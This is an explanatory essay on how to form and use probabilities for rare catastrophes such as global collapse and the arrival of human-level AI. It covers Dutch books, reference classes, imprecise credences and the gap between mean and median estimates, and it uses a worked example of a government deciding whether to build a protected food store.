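The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey connected credences to bets in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did so soon afterwards. On de Finetti's definition, your credence in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone with a credence of 10% thinks 10 cents is a fair price for that bet.

Treating credences as betting prices gives an argument that they should obey the laws of probability. Suppose you put 10% on a collapse that begins with a war, 10% on a collapse that begins some other way, and 15% on a collapse of either kind. An opponent sells you a bet on each of the first two for 10 cents and buys a bet on the third from you for 15 cents, with each bet paying a dollar if it wins. You are now down 5 cents. If a collapse happens, you win a dollar on one bet and owe a dollar on another,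 and if none happens, nobody owes anything, so you lose 5 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and they call credences *coherent* if nobody can make one against them.

Coherence is a weak requirement. A forecaster who puts 0.001% on collapse and one who puts 99% on it can both be coherent. The argument can reveal inconsistencies in a forecaster's probabilities, but it can't show that 10% is a better answer than 1%.

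The bets are also hard to take literally, because a collapse could leave nobody able to pay. One reply is that your credence is the price you regard as fair, whether or not you could collect. Another argument for coherence doesn't involve bets. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

In the example, changing 10%, 10% and 15% to 8.3%, 8.3% and 16.7% lowers the total squared error whether or not there is a collapse. The total falls from 0.0425 to 0.0417 if there is no collapse, and from 1.5425 to 1.5417 if there is a collapse of either kind. The improvement is tiny, but it doesn't depend on any bookmaker surviving.

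Ramsey also noticed that every decision is a kind of bet, and the winnings from some of these bets are things survivors could use. Suppose a government could spend $5 billion on a protected store of food, seeds and machine tools. If a collapse comes by 2100, the store prevents losses worth $100 billion in today's money, and otherwise it does nothing. The store is worth its cost if the probability of collapse by 2100 is above 5%. At 1% it prevents $1 billion of losses on average, and at 10% it prevents $10 billion.

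A decision to build the store doesn't reveal the government's exact credence, because the decision also depends on how much the government cares about the survivors. A government that valued the benefit at $200 billion would build at any probability above 2.5%.

### Choosing a reference class

Frequencies are an obvious source for a credence that fits the evidence, but every frequency depends on a reference class. A non-smoking philosophy professor gets one figure for his chance of living to 80 from the records of all men, another from those of non-smokers and a third from those of philosophy professors. Counting the years without a global collapse gave a 48% chance of one within 75 years when the count began with nuclear weapons, 23% when it began with industry and 1.5% when it began with the first states.

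Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the main rivals to frequentism face their own forms of the reference class problem. Other versions escape it, but in his view they do so by leaving unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. For example, an interpretation that asks only that a forecaster's probabilities be coherent doesn't require the forecaster to choose any particular reference class, and for the same reason it gives nobody else a reason to act on the forecaster's number.

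Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities. Requiring a reference class to take account of all the relevant evidence therefore doesn't settle which class is right. For example, someone who starts the count in 1945 already believes, independently of the count, that nuclear weapons made collapse much more likely, and that belief may well be right.

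Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can make the reference class problem small across many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. A hospital that predicts the survival of 100,000 patients can check its predictions against every group it cares about and correct them. Forecasters of global collapse can't do this, because they have only one case and it hasn't collapsed yet.

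### How much evidence stands behind a number

Two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of an argument. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and know nothing about a second coin, which might be biased either way. You might give heads a 50% chance for both. If each coin then lands heads once, Laplace's rule of succession moves the first probability from 50% to 50.5% and the second from 50% to 67%. A large change in a forecast after new evidence is therefore a sign of low weight. AI researchers brought their combined date for HLMI forward by thirteen years in little more than a year, which suggests that the old date had little weight.

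The sign is less useful for collapse. Experts' estimates of catastrophes not caused by AI hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, but little happened in those years that could have tested them. A forecast can stay the same because the evidence is good or because no new evidence comes in. Peden notes in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* that there is also no agreed way to measure weight directly.

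The American economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction, also in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, such as fires in a large number of insured houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. Halting collapse and HLMI are both uncertain in Knight's sense. Keynes thought that for some matters, including when a new invention would become obsolete, there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

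Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people bet differently when they don't know the odds. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles: 30 red, and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. People seem to be avoiding the bets with unknown odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions another possible explanation: people suspect that a stranger offering a bet knows something they don't.

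### Ranges instead of single numbers

Joyce and several other philosophers conclude that a single number misrepresents unspecific evidence, so they would represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities. One can picture the set as a committee in which each member has a precise credence. If every member puts the probability of collapse by 2100 somewhere between 1% and 10%, the committee has no agreed figure within that range, but its members all consider collapse less likely than a coin landing heads.

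Such a range is still enough to settle many decisions. If the government's store cost $0.5 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.5% and every member would vote to build it. At $12 billion every member would vote against it, and at $5 billion they disagree. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. The worst results come at 10%, where the store is worth its cost, so this rule favours building it. More permissive rules would allow either choice.

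Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this permissiveness allows foolish behaviour. Suppose your credence that HLMI will arrive by 2047 is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance.

| | HLMI by 2047 | No HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
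| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Your range includes values above and below both figures, so a permissive rule lets you decline A and then decline B, even though taking both would have guaranteed you $5. A person with a single credence would never turn down both, because every probability is below 60% or above 40%. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences.

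Defenders of ranges could avoid this problem by betting as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify valuing a $100 bet at exactly $45. He later published corrections that further weaken the case for the midpoint rule, since someone who follows it can end up betting in a way that fits no precise credence.

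Other replies to Elga are better. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and other philosophers found a rule for ranges that forbids declining both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also warn that Chandler's rule leads to strange choices in other cases.

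Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if an imprecise credence is vague in the way the word "tall" is. On a common account of vagueness, a claim is definitely true if it is true on every way of making the vague term precise. At every exact credence between 10% and 80%, you should take at least one of the bets. So it would be definitely true that you should take at least one, though not definite which.

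These replies seem good enough to make ranges respectable, at least for someone who plans the whole sequence of choices in advance. But ranges have another problem. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if HLMI is near as it is if HLMI is far off. A committee whose members ranged from 1% to 10% now ranges from 9% to 53%. That is reasonable, because even the most doubtful member has moved a long way. But a committee that ranges from 0% to 100% still ranges from 0% to 100%, however much evidence of this kind it sees. Someone who is *completely* agnostic about collapse or AI can therefore never learn from such evidence. To avoid this, forecasters have to rule out the extremes at the start, which again takes judgement.

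### When the argument itself may be wrong

A model's probability is correct only if the model is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a simple formula to allow for this. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance that the report is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total probability. This is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

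A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the flaws in risk estimates into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units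 and another expected metric.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that an American collider would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. It took about 30 steps to get there. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had in fact been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the argument. (They repaired it, and their corrected estimate was lower still.)

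The formula can also be applied to forecasts of collapse and AI. The first column of figures in the table gives the probability stated in each forecast, and the next two contain illustrative guesses.

| Forecast | If the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | If it is not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reassuring model of collapse by 2100 | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Bologna and Aquino's model of collapse | 90% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
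| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on transformative AGI by 2043 | 0.4% | 80% | 30% | 6.3% |

In all three rows, most of the result comes from the second term. Allowing for error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, but has little effect on moderate ones. If a model of collapse gives 12% and a forecaster would otherwise say 10%, the combined estimate will be between 10% and 12% however much the forecaster trusts the model.

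The method's weakness is that it needs a probability for the event if the argument fails, and this is hard to estimate. Ord and his co-authors admit that for colliders "we really have very little idea" what it should be. For collapse and AI, it has to come from other sources, such as surveys or historical frequencies, which have their own faults. The correction is still worth making, because leaving it out assumes that the argument cannot be wrong.

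Forecasters can also reduce the chance of error. Ord and his co-authors recommend using independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that one can hold if another fails. They also recommend checking a model's predictions of smaller, more common disasters against the record. For example, a model of global collapse might predict how often single countries suffer deep recessions.

### The mean and the median

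Long chains of uncertain steps cause a different problem. Suppose a collapse happens only if there is a world war by 2100 and the war destroys the world's industry. You think the probability of each step is equally likely to be 90%, 9% or 0.9%, and that learning one wouldn't change your estimate of the other. That gives nine equally likely combinations.

| Chance of collapse | Combinations out of nine | Contribution to the mean |
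|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1 | 9.0 points |
| 8.1% | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 0.81% | 3 | 0.27 points |
| 0.081% or less | 3 | 0.02 points |

The median is 0.81% and the mean is 11.1%, nearly fourteen times as large. The difference comes mostly from the single combination in which both probabilities are high. Low values don't offset high ones, because a product can't fall below zero but can rise far above a small median.

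*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), a contest essay about disasters caused by AI, shows the same effect with survey answers. Bates asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps that would together lead to a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

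Bates's best estimate, 1.6%, is the *geometric* mean of the products, which is calculated by averaging their logarithms. It is lower than both the ordinary mean and the median, and it is very sensitive to tiny values. If nine forecasters say 10% and a tenth says one in a trillion, the ordinary mean is 9% and the geometric mean is 0.8%. Random mixing leaves the ordinary mean at about 18.7% because the draws for the six steps are independent.

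For a decision like the government's store, the mean is the right number to use. The overall probability of collapse is the weighted average across the nine combinations, 11.1%. That is above the 5% break-even point, so the government should build the store, which costs $5 billion and prevents $11.1 billion of losses on average. If the government used the median of 0.81% instead, it would decide not to build.

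The median is still informative. The store is a waste of money in six of the nine combinations, so the government might want to find out more before building. If it could learn both probabilities first, it would build only in the other three and be about $3 billion better off on average. A study that established both probabilities would be worth any price below that. This supports Bates's advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

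These results depend on the steps being independent, as Bates acknowledges. If a person's errors on different steps tend to go in the same direction, high values occur together. In the two-step example, perfect correlation would leave the median at 0.81% but raise the mean from 11% to 27%.

### Acting on the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say that no good reference class exists, no well-tested theory predicts the event, and nobody has shown skill at judging anything so rare. These reasons largely apply to collapse as well. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense however likely one thinks extinction is.

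This is good advice for the store if it has other uses. If it also prevented $6 billion of losses from ordinary droughts and power cuts, the government should build it whether the probability of collapse is zero, 1% or 10%. But if the store is useful only after a collapse, the government can't avoid judging how likely a collapse is. Not building makes sense only if the probability is below 5%, or if the store is worth less than $100 billion. If the government refuses to name a number, it still makes that judgement, but others will find it harder to criticise.

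Scott Alexander defended using probabilities without frequencies in an essay the same year. He argued that a probability is more precise than a phrase such as "a small chance", and that giving one doesn't imply any particular amount of evidence. He also pointed to forecasters who give accurate probabilities for one-off events. His argument is persuasive about what the numbers mean, since "1%" and "10%" lead to different decisions about the store, while two officials could both say "unlikely" without noticing that they disagree. But his argument doesn't show which number is right, and forecasting records are weaker for events decades away.

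How far to trust a probability may depend on the method used to produce it. In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox assessed the methods for putting probabilities on existential hazards. They judged each method on its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, its accessibility to researchers with few resources, and its value for policy. They found no single best method, but complained that people often cite poor applications of a method when better ones exist. If the 1% came from a show of hands and the 10% from a careful study with several independent models, the government should lean towards building. If both figures came from careful studies, comparing the methods would not help it much.

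Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, replied that better methods generally take more work, and that only some decisions require the probability. If the store costs $5 billion, whether to build it depends on whether the probability is 1% or 10%, so a better estimate is worth paying for. If it costs $0.5 billion, it is worth building at either probability, and further study would waste time. Bates thinks most work on AI risk is currently like the cheaper store, with so many inexpensive measures still untried that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 10%. That may be true of research grants, but it is much less likely to be true of a measure as costly as halting AI development.

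Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. By the same reasoning, a collapse deserves a plan whether its probability is 1% or 10%. This is sensible for plans, which cost little, but the store costs $5 billion that the government could spend on preparing for something else. To divide money among several plausible scenarios, planners need at least a rough idea of which are more likely.

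Sarma and colleagues also suggest conditional forecasts, which estimate how a policy would change the outcome, and triggers, which are observable events that lead a government to revise its plans. One proposed trigger is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. If METR's longest time horizons keep growing from 27 hours at their recent pace, they will reach 80 hours, or about two weeks of work, in about May 2027. A government that reviews its AI plans once a year could easily notice the trigger months late.

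Triggers are less useful for a sudden collapse. A government might have years to build up food stores during a slow decline in harvests, but only hours before a nuclear war. It therefore has to judge in advance whether the probability of a sudden disaster is closer to 1% or to 10%.
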